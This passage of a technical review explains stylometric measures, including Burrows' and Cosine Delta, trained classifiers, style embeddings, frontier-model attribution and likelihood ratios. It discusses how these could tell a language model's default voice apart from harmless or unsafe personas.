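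Evert and colleagues suggest that an author departs from the average in a characteristic pattern, but more strongly in some books than in others. If the invented persona also wrote a text at half strength, with z-scores of −0.5, −0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, its Burrows' Delta from the full-strength persona would be 0.7. Its Cosine Delta would be zero, because the two arrows point the same way. *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution* (Evert, Proisl and colleagues, 2017), a later study by the same group, tested the idea by replacing every z-score with +1, 0 or −1, for above, near or below average. This keeps the pattern but discards the strength of each preference, and the novels still grouped by author almost as well as with normalisation.

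For an unsafe persona, though, the researcher may also want to measure strength. Burrows' Delta from the default voice falls from 1.8 for the full-strength persona to 1.1 for the half-strength one, while the cosine stays at −0.30. If a persona faded like this over a long conversation, Cosine Delta would not show the change, so a study of personas should report both measures.

The ranking of the measures held up when Pronin and Kazartsev repeated the test on the same three collections of novels. Cosine Delta again scored consistently well, as did their new measure based on the rank order of words. These two measures also did best on 639 Russian texts by 89 authors. But the texts in both tests are mostly long literary works, and a different measure could be best for a few thousand words of chatbot prose.

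### Reading a distance as a probability

Delta began as a practical procedure without a theory behind it. Stein and Argamon, in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, showed that it can be read as a ranking of authors by probability. Suppose that an author has a typical rate for each word, that the rates in individual texts scatter around it in a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak with a tail on each side), and that each word varies independently of the others. The probability of a text then falls exponentially as its distance from the author's typical rates grows:

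probability ∝ exp(−n × Delta)

The author with the smallest Delta is therefore the most probable. If the rates follow a normal distribution instead, the same argument leads to Quadratic Delta, which uses squared differences.

These assumptions are only roughly true. Words don't vary independently, since a text that uses "I" often will usually use "my" often too. The standard deviation is also the natural measure of spread for a bell curve, not for a Laplace distribution. Jannidis, Pielström and colleagues found in *Improving Burrows' Delta* that word rates in English novels fit a bell curve much better than a Laplace distribution. That should have favoured Quadratic Delta, but the original measure did better. Rotated Delta, a variant that allows for words whose rates rise and fall together, also did much worse than the theory predicted. Argamon's interpretation makes Delta's assumptions explicit,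 but it doesn't explain why the method works so well.

Converting distances into odds requires care because the result depends on the choice of a constant. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* proposes giving each candidate a probability proportional to exp(−c × Delta), where c is that constant. For the ChatGPT sample that lay 0.92 from ChatGPT's texts and 1.49 from Gemini's, the formula gives ChatGPT a 64 percent probability of being the author if c is 1, and 99.7 percent if c is 10. The probability means little until someone has set c using texts of known origin, and even then it assumes that one of the listed candidates is the author.

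Stein and Argamon also advise using Delta only on documents of one well-defined type, because it assumes that the word rates of different authors have distributions of similar shape. This is another reason to prompt both voices for the same form of reply.

### How much text Delta needs

A 200-word reply contains about ten instances of a word with a rate of 5 percent, and by chance it might easily contain seven or thirteen. If each word in a text were an independent draw, the sampling error of the rate would be

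√(p × (1 − p) / N)

where p is the true rate and N is the number of words in the text. The table applies this to a 5 percent word. Its last column assumes that the word has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in the reference corpus, and gives the average gap in z-scores that chance alone would produce between two texts in the same voice.

| Words in each text | Expected count | Sampling error (percentage points) | Average chance gap in z-scores |
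|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,500 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the worked example, the two voices were 2 apart on "the", but two 200-word replies in the same voice would be 1.7 apart on average. A longer list of words doesn't fix this. Delta averages absolute differences, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out, and short texts look far apart even when the voice is the same. The problem is worse for rarer words, because a word with a rate of 0.5 percent should appear only once in 200 words, which makes the sampling error as large as the rate.

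The remedy is to pool replies. Burrows thought Delta could identify the most likely author of texts longer than about 1,500 words and help narrow the list of candidates for much shorter ones. But Eder (2015), in *Does size matter?*, found that reliable attribution required from 2,500 words for Latin prose to about 5,000 for novels in English, German, Polish and Hungarian. Other attribution methods needed about as much text. In Proisl, Evert and colleagues' *Delta vs. N-Gram Tracing*, Cosine Delta became less accurate when texts were shorter than 5,000 to 7,000 words. *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* lowers the minimum to under 2,000 words, but only for texts with a clear authorial signal. A few novels in that study were never attributed to the right author at any length.

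Eder also found that words picked at random from across a book worked much better than a continuous passage of the same length. Words come in clumps (a stretch of dialogue is full of "I" and "you"), so the formula above understates the error for ordinary prose. A pool of short replies to many different questions should be less affected by clumping than one long monologue.

These minimum lengths come mostly from tests with many candidate authors. Separating two voices is easier, and a flamboyant villain persona may be recognizable from far less text than a novelist. The protocol in the previous section would supply plenty of text. If replies average 200 words, each voice has ten blocks of 20,000 words, and each block contains one reply to each of the 100 measurement questions. A researcher can then shorten the blocks step by step to find the length at which the two voices can no longer be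 told apart.

None of this helps much with a single reply. For a short text and a lot of comparison text, Proisl and colleagues had more success with n-gram tracing, which measures what share of the short text's word or character sequences also occur in each candidate's writing. With 25 candidates and 30,000 words from each comparison novel, it identified the right author for about half of 250-word fragments, compared with 4 percent for guessing. But sequences such as "bread box" depend on the topic, so matching the questions would matter even more than it does for Delta.

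### How the reference corpus changes the answer

When Delta subtracts one z-score from another, the reference corpus's mean rate cancels out:

(rate in A − mean) / SD − (rate in B − mean) / SD = (rate in A − rate in B) / SD

As Stein and Argamon point out, the reference corpus therefore affects Burrows' Delta only through each word's standard deviation (SD), unless it is also used to choose the words. The effect is still large. Suppose "the" falls from 6 percent in the default voice to 4 percent in the persona, and "I" rises from 0.5 to 3.5 percent. The standard deviations below are invented, but they follow the likely order, since people vary more in their use of "I" than assistants do in their default voices.

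| Reference corpus | SD of "the" | SD of "I" | Gap for "the" | Gap for "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts by many people | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Default replies from many models | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Default replies from this model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 | 15 |

The same two voices are 2.5 apart on average with the human corpus and 9.5 apart with the single-model corpus, where "I" also accounts for a larger share of the distance. Every row is correct, but each uses a different unit. With human texts, the unit is the variation among people, so the result shows whether the persona differs from the default voice as much as one person differs from another. With many models, the unit is the variation among their default voices. With one model, it is that model's own variation from block to block. This last scale is the most sensitive for detecting a change but the worst for comparing models, because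 a model with a very uniform default voice would get a very large distance for a modest change of style.

Cosine Delta also depends on the means, because they set the point where the arrows start. If the reference corpus holds only default-voice texts, the average default voice has a z-score of zero on every word, so its arrow has no length or direction, and the arrows of individual default blocks point in random directions. If the corpus holds only the two voices, the mean lies between them, so their average profiles always point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1 however small the difference. Burrows' Delta between those two averages can't exceed 2 if the corpus has equal numbers of texts in each voice, because a wider gap also increases the standard deviation. Pronin and Kazartsev suggest restricting the corpus to the authors being compared, or to one period or genre,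 to bring out their individual habits. That is reasonable for finding distinctive words, but a corpus of only the two voices is unsuitable for measuring the distance between them.

Experiments on novels show that the choice of texts can substantially affect accuracy. Proisl and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of 25 German authors, with three novels per author, each cut to 30,000 words. The accuracy of Cosine Delta ranged from 80 to 100 percent across the sets. Even with the same 25 authors, swapping one novel for another could change accuracy by 15 points. Changing the set changed both the candidates and the standard deviations, so these figures combine the two effects.

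The best reference for comparing several models is probably a fixed collection of default-voice replies from many models to the same questions, cut to the same length as the blocks under study. Short reference texts inflate the standard deviations, which shrinks every distance. Repeating the analysis with human texts as the reference would show whether the ranking of models depends on the choice of reference.

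### From distances to a separation score

To interpret a Delta of 1.8 between two voices, the researcher needs to know the typical Delta between two blocks in the same voice. Jannidis and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to judge each measure, rating it higher when it produced a larger gap between same-author and different-author distances. For personas, the corresponding sets are within-voice distances (default to default, and persona to persona) and between-voice distances.

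AUC, which Stein and Argamon proposed for comparing versions of Delta, summarizes how much the within-voice and between-voice distances overlap. In an invented example with three blocks in each voice, the six within-voice distances are 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3, and the nine between-voice distances are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8. Pairing each within-voice distance with each between-voice distance gives 54 pairs. The between-voice distance is larger in 51 of them, so the AUC is 51 / 54, or 0.94.

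The 15 distances come from only six blocks, and one odd block affects five of them, so they aren't independent, as an ordinary significance test would assume. A label-permutation test doesn't need that assumption. The researcher keeps the distances, shuffles the labels "default" and "persona" among the blocks, and recalculates the AUC, repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an AUC at least as high as the real one. Six blocks split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1, even for an AUC of 1.0. Ten blocks per voice allow 92,378 splits, which is plenty.

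A low p-value shows that the voices differ, but the reason could be trivial. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) has useful controls for this. It uses a classifier trained on 157 function words to test whether papers at CHI, a computing conference, changed in style after language models arrived. Besides shuffling the labels, the study splits the papers at 2014, a year when nothing special happened, to see what AUC an arbitrary split produces. It also trains a model on the 300 most frequent content words to see what AUC topic alone produces. For personas, the equivalent of the 2014 split would be to compare two runs of the default voice, which should give an AUC close to 0.5.

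The AUC also depends on block length. As blocks grow, chance variation shrinks and any real difference, however slight, pushes the score towards 1.0, so two models' scores are comparable only if their blocks are equally long. The same goes for the spread within each voice. *Detecting multiple authorship of United States Supreme Court legal decisions* (2011) explains that the spread of a function word's rate across a judge's opinions depends on how long the opinions are and how common the word is, as well as on how variable the judge's style is. The CHI study had this problem with Delta because some years had only 29 papers and others up to 1,703. It built every year's profile from a random 29 papers and averaged the results over 60 draws.

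Once two personas both reach 1.0, the AUC can't rank them, and the researcher has to rank them by the average between-voice distance minus the average within-voice distance. Reporting the within-voice distances separately also helps. If a persona is theatrical in some blocks and flat in others, its blocks will be far from one another, which lowers the AUC even when all of them are far from the default voice.

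Forensic linguists need to judge whether the same person wrote two particular texts. Ishihara converts the distance between the texts into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that distance is if one person wrote both than if two people did. Ishihara tried Manhattan distance (used in Burrows' Delta), Euclidean distance and cosine distance on the z-scored frequencies of common words. With enough blocks of known origin, the same conversion would work for a new block that might belong to either voice.

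### Delta on text written by language models

O'Sullivan applied Burrows' Delta, with the 100 most frequent words, to 250 stories by crowdworkers, 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 50 by Llama 3 70B. Each story continued one of two prompts about a person who creates an artificial human. Each model's stories formed a tight cluster, tighter for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, while the human stories were widely scattered. Part of that contrast comes from the study's design, because many people wrote the human stories while a single model wrote each cluster of model stories. The crowdworkers were asked for stories of 150 to 500 words, well below the usual minimum for Delta. Clear clusters still appeared, which suggests that default voices can be consistent enough to detect despite considerable noise. The evidence is a tree diagram and a scatter plot, which show the grouping but don't quantify the separation.

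Researchers have also used Delta to measure how far a model's rewriting moves a text from its original style. This is closer to comparing a default voice with a persona, because the content stays roughly the same. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compares personal narratives averaging 244 words before and after models rewrote them. Because the texts were short, its main analysis uses character sequences and word length, with Delta only as a check. Even with the model that preserved style best, over 85 percent of the rewritten texts could not be matched to their originals by style.

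Arnold (2026), in *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, used 9,691 web documents to study two systems that rewrite text to hide its author's identity. One system, built on GPT-2, paraphrases whole sentences, and the other substitutes words in context. The substitution system's output had a lower Delta from the originals at every privacy setting. As the settings relaxed, its output moved towards the original style, but the paraphraser's output stopped at a fixed distance from it. Arnold attributes this limit to the narrow range of styles in the paraphrases the system was trained on. A fine-tuned persona's style could be limited in the same way by the answers it was trained on.

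*Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta* (Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya, 2025) may be the closest published parallel to a persona study. The researchers had models write Russian diary entries in the style of the writer Mikhail Prishvin. They gave four models two genuine entries as examples in the prompt, and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B on real diaries. They tested how well different versions of Delta separated the imitations from human diaries. The classic version, based on single words, reached an adjusted Rand index of about 0.53. Cosine Delta on three-word sequences reached about 0.70, while a neural classifier trained for the task reached only 0.28. Three-word sequences capture stock phrases that single words miss, but they also carry more of the topic. The imitations remained detectable, and they came from both prompting and fine-tuning, which are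 two of the routes to an unsafe persona. The study doesn't show how far each model moved from its default voice, because that would also require diary entries that the same models wrote without Prishvin's examples or name.

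## Neural attribution and learned style measures

Burrows' Delta compares only word frequencies and needs a lot of text. Neural networks can also pick up word order, punctuation, layout and stock phrases, and they often work on a single reply. But it is much harder to tell what they have measured. A researcher comparing a model's two voices can train a classifier on labelled replies, use a style embedding already trained on many human authors, or ask a frontier model (one of the most capable current models) who wrote a text.

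### Classifiers trained on labelled replies

A classifier takes a text and outputs a probability for each label, here "default voice" and "unsafe persona". The researcher trains it on thousands of labelled replies. For each reply, the training program computes a loss, usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, and adjusts the network to make the loss smaller. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. The researcher then measures accuracy on replies held back from training.

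Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, used this method on five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They collected 11,000 replies from each model to the same prompts and trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model. The classifier identified the correct model for 97.1 percent of the remaining replies, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

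The models are now old, but the controls are still useful. With punctuation and formatting removed, the classifier's accuracy was 95.1 percent. Shuffling the remaining words only lowered it to 88.9 percent, so much of the difference lies in which words a model uses, which is the assumption behind Delta. Formatting alone, with all the text replaced by a placeholder, gave 73.1 percent. Accuracy was 91.4 percent after another model paraphrased every reply and 58.1 percent when the replies were reduced to summaries, so the classifier was using the content of the replies as well as their style.

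Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers on pairs, which gives a rough scale for judging a persona's score.

| Two sets of replies | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| One Llama model with two different sampling methods | 50.0 to 59.6% |
| Llama and Gemma base models, both trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues | 59.8% |
| Two sizes of Qwen2.5 | 63.1 to 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B before and after post-training | 96.8% |
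| Chat models from two companies | 97.2 to 99.9% |
| One Qwen base model, trained on Llama's replies or on Gemma's | 98.9% |

A small accidental difference in sampling settings is unlikely to explain a high score, though the study tested temperatures only up to 1. The two rows about further training matter more for personas. Different models became hard to tell apart after training on the same text, and copies of one model became almost perfectly separable after training on different text. These results support the concern that a fine-tuned persona inherits the habits of whoever wrote its training answers.

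A classifier that attributes text to a fixed list of sources always picks one from that list. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8 percent of Grok's replies to ChatGPT. A classifier trained only on a default voice and a villain persona would likewise assign a pirate persona's replies to one of those two.

It will also use topic if topic predicts the label. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured this with English translations of the Bible, which put the same content in different styles. They controlled how much content the styles shared with a quantity

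α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a passage comes from, and I(C; S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the content is known. If each translation supplies different passages, α is 0. If both supply all the same passages, α is 1.

A classifier trained on two translations with no passages in common (α = 0) scored 94.9 percent on test data of the same kind but 55.3 percent, barely above chance, when the translations shared all their passages (α = 1). A classifier trained with α = 1 scored 86.7 percent on that harder test and about the same on all the others. The first classifier had learned much less about style, despite its higher score on its own kind of data. Asking both voices the same questions sets α to 1 for the questions, but not necessarily for the answers.

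### Style embeddings and how topic leaks in

A style embedding turns a text into a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that texts by the same author lie close together. It has usually been trained on writing by human authors, so a researcher can apply it to a new persona without further training. One widely used network, LUAR, was trained on the Reddit Million User Dataset, which *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* describes as over 300 million comments from a million users.

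Training is contrastive, which means that it pulls some pairs of texts together and pushes others apart. A common version uses triplets: an anchor text a, a positive text p by the same author, and a negative text n by someone else. If f is the network that produces the vectors, the loss for one triplet is

loss = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + m)

The first term is the squared distance from the anchor to the positive, and the second is the squared distance from the anchor to the negative. The margin m is how much larger the second must be than the first for the loss to reach zero. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sets m to 0.1. If the squared distances are 0.30 and 0.35, the loss is 0.05, and training moves the vectors to reduce it. If the second squared distance is instead 0.40 or more, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training.

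This formula has no term for style. Suppose the anchor praises a Spider-Man game, the positive is another comment by the same fan about the same game, and the negative is a stranger's complaint about a missing Android version. The network can reduce its loss just by recognising Spider-Man. Patel and colleagues found a triplet like this in the training data for the earlier embedding from *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022), even though that project had tried to prevent it. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the project used a comment's conversation or subreddit as a stand-in for its topic. But people write about the same thing in different subreddits, and one conversation can cover several subjects.

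Patel and colleagues had GPT-4 write the sentences for the triplets instead. For each of 40 style features, such as the active voice, it wrote 100 pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, one with the feature and one with less of it or none. In each triplet, the positive shares the anchor's style but not its subject. In half the triplets, the negative says the same thing as the anchor in a different style, so matching by subject gives the wrong answer.

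The STEL-or-Content task tests whether an embedding places a sentence closer to one with the same style but different content than to one with the same content but a different style. Guessing would score 0.5. LUAR averaged 0.03, so it nearly always matched sentences by content. The embedding from *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* averaged 0.22, StyleDistance 0.29, and a version of StyleDistance trained only on GPT-4's sentences 0.31. Even the best of them matched sentences by content more than two-thirds of the time. Results also varied by feature, with StyleDistance scoring 0.72 on formality but only 0.20 on contractions.

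The test is hard because it uses single sentences and always sets style against content. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) gave LUAR's method much more text, usually 16 comments or reviews by one author at a time. They hid all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the training data, nearly half of the words, and then tested the network on ordinary text. The network found other writing by the same author almost as well as one trained on unmasked text, and in some cases better. So the method can learn a good deal from grammar and function words when content words are masked, but the researchers still expected the vectors to contain some information about topic.

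Newer work hasn't settled how to separate style from content. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) argues that a single network typically mixes the two, and trains separate parts for each. *AuthorMix* (2026) includes a style embedding that is still trained on triplets, but with passages from Project Gutenberg books grouped by topic. The positive comes from a different topic group than the anchor, and the negative comes from the same group as the anchor. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) says it is an open question whether style and content can be separated at all.

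A practical way to compare two voices of one model is to average each voice's vectors over many replies to the same questions. Both averages then cover roughly the same subjects, so the distance between them is more likely to come from style. Comparing single replies would be a mistake, because a villain's answer about bread may lie closer to the assistant's answer about bread than to the villain's own answer about tax. An embedding trained on Reddit users may also be insensitive to the differences that matter between personas. Testing it on a few harmless personas with obviously different voices would reveal this.

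### Asking a frontier model who wrote the text

A frontier model needs no special training for attribution, because its training data already includes a great deal of text by people and by other models. Desai and colleagues asked each detector model to identify the developer, model family and version behind a text. They also asked it to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, name the decisive factor and state its confidence. The 2,542 English texts came from 34 models by 11 developers.

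Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the developer for 98 percent of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 20 percent of texts by the other eight developers' models. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with 99.8 and 35 percent, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59 and 0.2 percent. These figures overstate how reliable an attribution is when the true developer is unknown. Fable 5.2 attributed so many other companies' texts to OpenAI that only 39 percent of its OpenAI attributions were correct. It also named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

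The explanations are detailed enough to build a style profile of each developer's models. In the detectors' accounts, GPT models hedge, point out gaps in the evidence and often use aphorisms. Claude models use dry wit, end quietly and put spaces around dashes. Gemini models pile up adjectives and clichés, and mix curly with straight quotation marks. Some of these traits, such as the spaced dashes, are easy to count.

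Delta, which Desai and colleagues calculated from 150 common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting, provides an independent check on the detectors' attributions. The closer another developer's model was to Claude relative to GPT, the more of its texts the detectors attributed to Claude (rank correlation 0.85, where 1 is perfect). The detectors' mistakes therefore mostly followed real similarities in style.

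The reasons they give are less trustworthy than their verdicts. In a separate task, Opus 5.5 had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a text, and it sometimes argued that the writer must be human because the text contained a date from before language models existed. But when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice, so the dates evidently hadn't determined its verdicts. Pairs of detectors in that task agreed on 96 or 97 percent of their verdicts on prose, but their agreement on which evidence was decisive was only 0.63 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

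A detector also has no prior knowledge of an unsafe persona that has only just appeared. With human writers, accuracy depended heavily on familiarity. Fable 5.2 named the author of 76 percent of anonymous conference reviews by people it had rated as very familiar, and of none by people it had rated as unknown. A sensible adaptation would be to show the detector several replies in each voice, labelled only A and B, and ask which set a new reply belongs with. Desai and colleagues gave no such examples, so their accuracy figures don't carry over to this task.

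### Expressing the evidence as a likelihood ratio

None of these methods directly gives the strength of the evidence. A cosine similarity of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80 percent chance that two texts share an author, and a classifier's probabilities can be overconfident. A likelihood ratio (LR), like those that Ishihara computed from word distances, does express it. For two voices of one model, it is

LR = P(evidence if the persona wrote the reply) / P(evidence if the default voice wrote it)

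A ratio of 20 doesn't mean that the persona is 20 times as likely to have written the reply, because that also depends on how common the persona is:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, explain how to turn scores into likelihood ratios through calibration, and note that LUAR's raw scores are suitable only for comparing texts with one another. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) calls LUAR's scores "calibrated", but in the looser sense that researchers know the typical scores for same-author and different-author pairs. Calibration to likelihood ratios uses those typical scores.

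1. Take questions that played no part in training the classifier or choosing the words, and collect replies in both voices. Their length should match that of the texts to be judged.
2. Give each text a score that rises with its resemblance to the persona. With Delta, this could be its distance from a sample of the default voice minus its distance from a sample of the persona.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the voice from the score, giving both voices equal weight. This produces two constants, a and b, such that ln(LR) = a + b × score.
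4. Check the resulting ratios on a third set of questions.

Suppose a is −0.5 and b is 4. A text with a score of 0.9 then has a log ratio of 3.1 and an LR of about 22. If the persona writes one text in every hundred, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 22 to 99, so the chance that the persona wrote the text is still only about 18 percent.

The usual measure for the check in step 4 is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

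Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over persona texts + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over default texts]

The penalty for a ratio of 22 is 0.06 if the persona wrote the text but 4.5 if the default voice wrote it, so confident mistakes raise Cllr sharply. A system that always outputs a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1 and is useless. Lower values are better, though Barlow and colleagues point out that nobody has established what counts as a good value.

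Calibration holds only for conditions like those of the calibration texts. Barlow and colleagues note that forensic linguists often can't find enough comparable texts for cases involving something like a threat. Similarly, ratios calibrated on answers to harmless questions may be wrong for harmful answers, which tend to have a different register. The ratio also compares only two explanations, so a reply in a pirate persona could favour the villain over the default voice by 1,000 to 1 simply because it is so unlike the default. Including several harmless personas among the alternatives makes the ratio less misleading.

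If the voices are so distinct that every persona text in the calibration set scores higher than every default text, the logistic regression can always improve its fit by making b larger. The ratios then grow without limit, even though a hundred texts, for example, can't support odds of a million to one. To prevent this, the researcher can penalise large values of b or cap the ratios at a level the sample size justifies.

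Barlow and colleagues propose corrections that let LambdaG, a verification method based on word sequences in masked text, work without calibration data. The better correction, which adjusts for length and repetition, beat logistic regression in about 45 percent of tests across 15 collections of human writing. A logistic regression can also combine Delta with an embedding score. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) combines stylometric and embedding systems for Japanese text.

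### How the neural measures compare with Delta

| Measure | Text needed for a judgment | Tracing a result to its causes | Sensitivity to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burrows' Delta | Usually thousands of words | Exact, word by word | Low with function words only, higher with longer lists |
| Trained classifier | One reply | Indirect, through tests such as shuffling | High, unless the voices share their content |
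| Style embedding | Several short texts | Poor, since single coordinates have no meaning | Often high, and lower after averaging over matched questions |
| Frontier model | One text | Readable reasons that may not be the real ones | High |

The text lengths aren't strictly comparable, since Sun and colleagues' classifier chose among only four or five models. It gained little from text beyond the first 256 tokens of a reply, but it needed far more text for training and kept improving up to about 10,000 replies per model. An embedding avoids the need to collect that much training text. On a collection of blogs, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* reports an AUC of 0.76 for LUAR with single posts and 0.96 with five posts combined.

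Opus 5.5 correctly identified the developer of all 29 texts under 500 words by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Short texts by people were much harder to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14 percent of stories by people under 500 words long and 43 percent of those over 4,000 words.

Desai and colleagues also tested how well a frontier model could identify authors from content alone. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords describing a recent research paper and asked for two researchers who work on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12 percent of the time, and 53 percent of the time when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and had to name the author, it was right 76 percent of the time. Similarly, a detector that reads a villain's instructions for a crime could recognise the persona from the crime rather than the writing style.

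A simple linear classifier is a reasonable compromise for judging a single reply when the reasons matter. Sun and colleagues trained one on the frequencies of words and word pairs, and it identified the right chat model 85.5 percent of the time. Because its weights can be read directly, they could see that ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", and Claude "according to" and "based on".

### Why accurate classification is not a large distance

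A classifier can perfectly separate two voices that are almost no distance apart by Burrows' Delta. For example, a persona might write exactly like the default voice but end every reply with "my friend", a phrase the default voice never uses. That phrase alone is enough for a classifier to reach 100 percent accuracy. In a 300-word reply, one extra "my" raises the word's rate by a third of a percentage point. If that equals the word's standard deviation, its z-score rises by 1. This adds about 0.007 to Delta when averaged over a list of 150 words, with the others almost unchanged.

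Many slight differences can have the same effect as one reliable marker. Suppose that n words vary independently, and that the persona shifts the rate of each by d standard deviations, measured within each voice. The best possible classifier then has an accuracy of

Φ(d × √n / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. A shift of 0.3 is too small to notice in any one word, and a single such word gives 56 percent accuracy. A hundred of them give 93 percent. Real words aren't independent, so the gain is smaller in practice, but the average shift stays at 0.3 however many words the classifier uses.

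In Sun and colleagues' study, classifiers told any two chat models apart at least 97 percent of the time. Yet on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share, replies to the same prompt scored 0.50 when they came from different models and 0.66 when they came from the same model. This gap is clear but much less dramatic than the accuracy suggests. Some of the accuracy came from very small markers, since a classifier given only the first token of a reply could identify the right chat model about half the time.

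A persona can also have a large average distance from the default voice and still be hard to identify from single replies. If half its replies are very theatrical and the rest are indistinguishable from the assistant's, no classifier can get much beyond 75 percent accuracy on single replies. A persona that differs mildly in every reply could have a smaller average distance and be much easier to identify.

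To find out whether a persona differs from the default voice in only a few words or across its whole vocabulary, a researcher can remove the words that contribute most to the classification, retrain the classifier, and repeat. Authorship researchers call this unmasking. Accuracy collapses after a few rounds in the first case and falls slowly in the second. Two personas that are both classified with 99 percent accuracy at first may give quite different results.

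## How far one model's writing style moves between personas

A model's style may move as far from its default voice when it plays a nervous customer as when it plays a villain. To judge whether an unsafe persona is unusually distinct, researchers therefore need to know how far the same model's style moves when it plays harmless characters. There is little published evidence on this. Most studies compare one persona with another, or a model's imitation of a person with that person's own writing, and few include the default voice.

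Early work relied partly on readers' judgments. *PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models with assigned personalities wrote in word patterns typical of those traits in human writing. Readers could recognise some traits with up to 80 percent accuracy, but they did much worse when they knew an AI had written the texts. Because readers' beliefs about the author affected their judgments, their impressions are a poor substitute for counts of stylistic features.

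### Eight simulated customers

The most detailed measurements come from *Back in Style*, in which ten models (counting Gemini 3.5 Flash at two reasoning settings as two models) played eight types of customer, including an Anxious Inquirer, a Frustrated Complainer and a Tech-Savvy Expert. The customers talked to five customer-service agents about tasks such as booking an appointment. Removing failed calls and chats left 4,103 conversations.

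Each customer was described to the models in two ways. The first used adjectives such as "hesitant" and "apologetic", along with a few example phrases. The second specified a level, from none to high, for each of eight stylistic features, including hedging, politeness, filler words, words in capitals, and acronyms such as "lol". The second description also included rules against behaving like an assistant.

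To compare two conversations, the researchers joined the customer's messages in each one and counted sequences of two to four characters, giving less weight to sequences that appear in most conversations. Sequences this short reflect spelling, word endings and function words more than topic. The researchers took the cosine similarity of the two sets of weighted counts. The AUC measures how well this similarity separates pairs of conversations by the same customer from pairs by different customers.

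| Model | AUC with adjectives | AUC with stylistic rates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o realtime (voice) | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low reasoning | 0.41 | 0.42 |
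| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 0.41 |

When customers were described with adjectives, most models made them about as hard to tell apart as if they had all been one person. When they were described with stylistic rates, the OpenAI and Claude models separated them moderately and Google's almost not at all. A model's developer mattered more than its general ability, since the small Claude Haiku 4.5 separated customers nearly as well as Opus 5 and much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

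The study's design probably explains the scores below 0.5, which seem to imply that customers resembled each other more than they resembled themselves. Each customer did each of an agent's five tasks once, so two conversations by the same customer always concerned different tasks, while one in five pairs by different customers concerned the same task. If the personas had no effect, and sharing a task always made two conversations more alike than any pair with different tasks, the AUC would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. The score expected from personas with no effect therefore lies somewhere between 0.40 and 0.50, and Opus 5's score of 0.57 with adjectives may reflect a larger effect than it seems to.

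Some customers were much easier to recognise than others. Measured by stylistic rates, the Anxious Inquirer's conversations in Opus 5 had an average similarity of 0.60 to one another and 0.38 to other customers' conversations. For the Busy Multitasker, the figures were 0.19 and 0.24. The researchers had defined the Busy Multitasker and the Tech-Savvy Expert mainly by features they lacked, and in every model each one's conversations were at least as similar to other customers' conversations as to one another. Length may partly explain this, because terse customers write very short texts, which have few character sequences in common.

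The Frustrated Complainer, the persona closest to a hostile one, also stood out very little. Its conversations were at most 0.05 more similar to one another than to other customers' conversations in any model. On this measure, it was much less distinctive than an anxious customer who hedged and apologised. A villain who threatens people in otherwise ordinary sentences might be similarly hard to identify by style.

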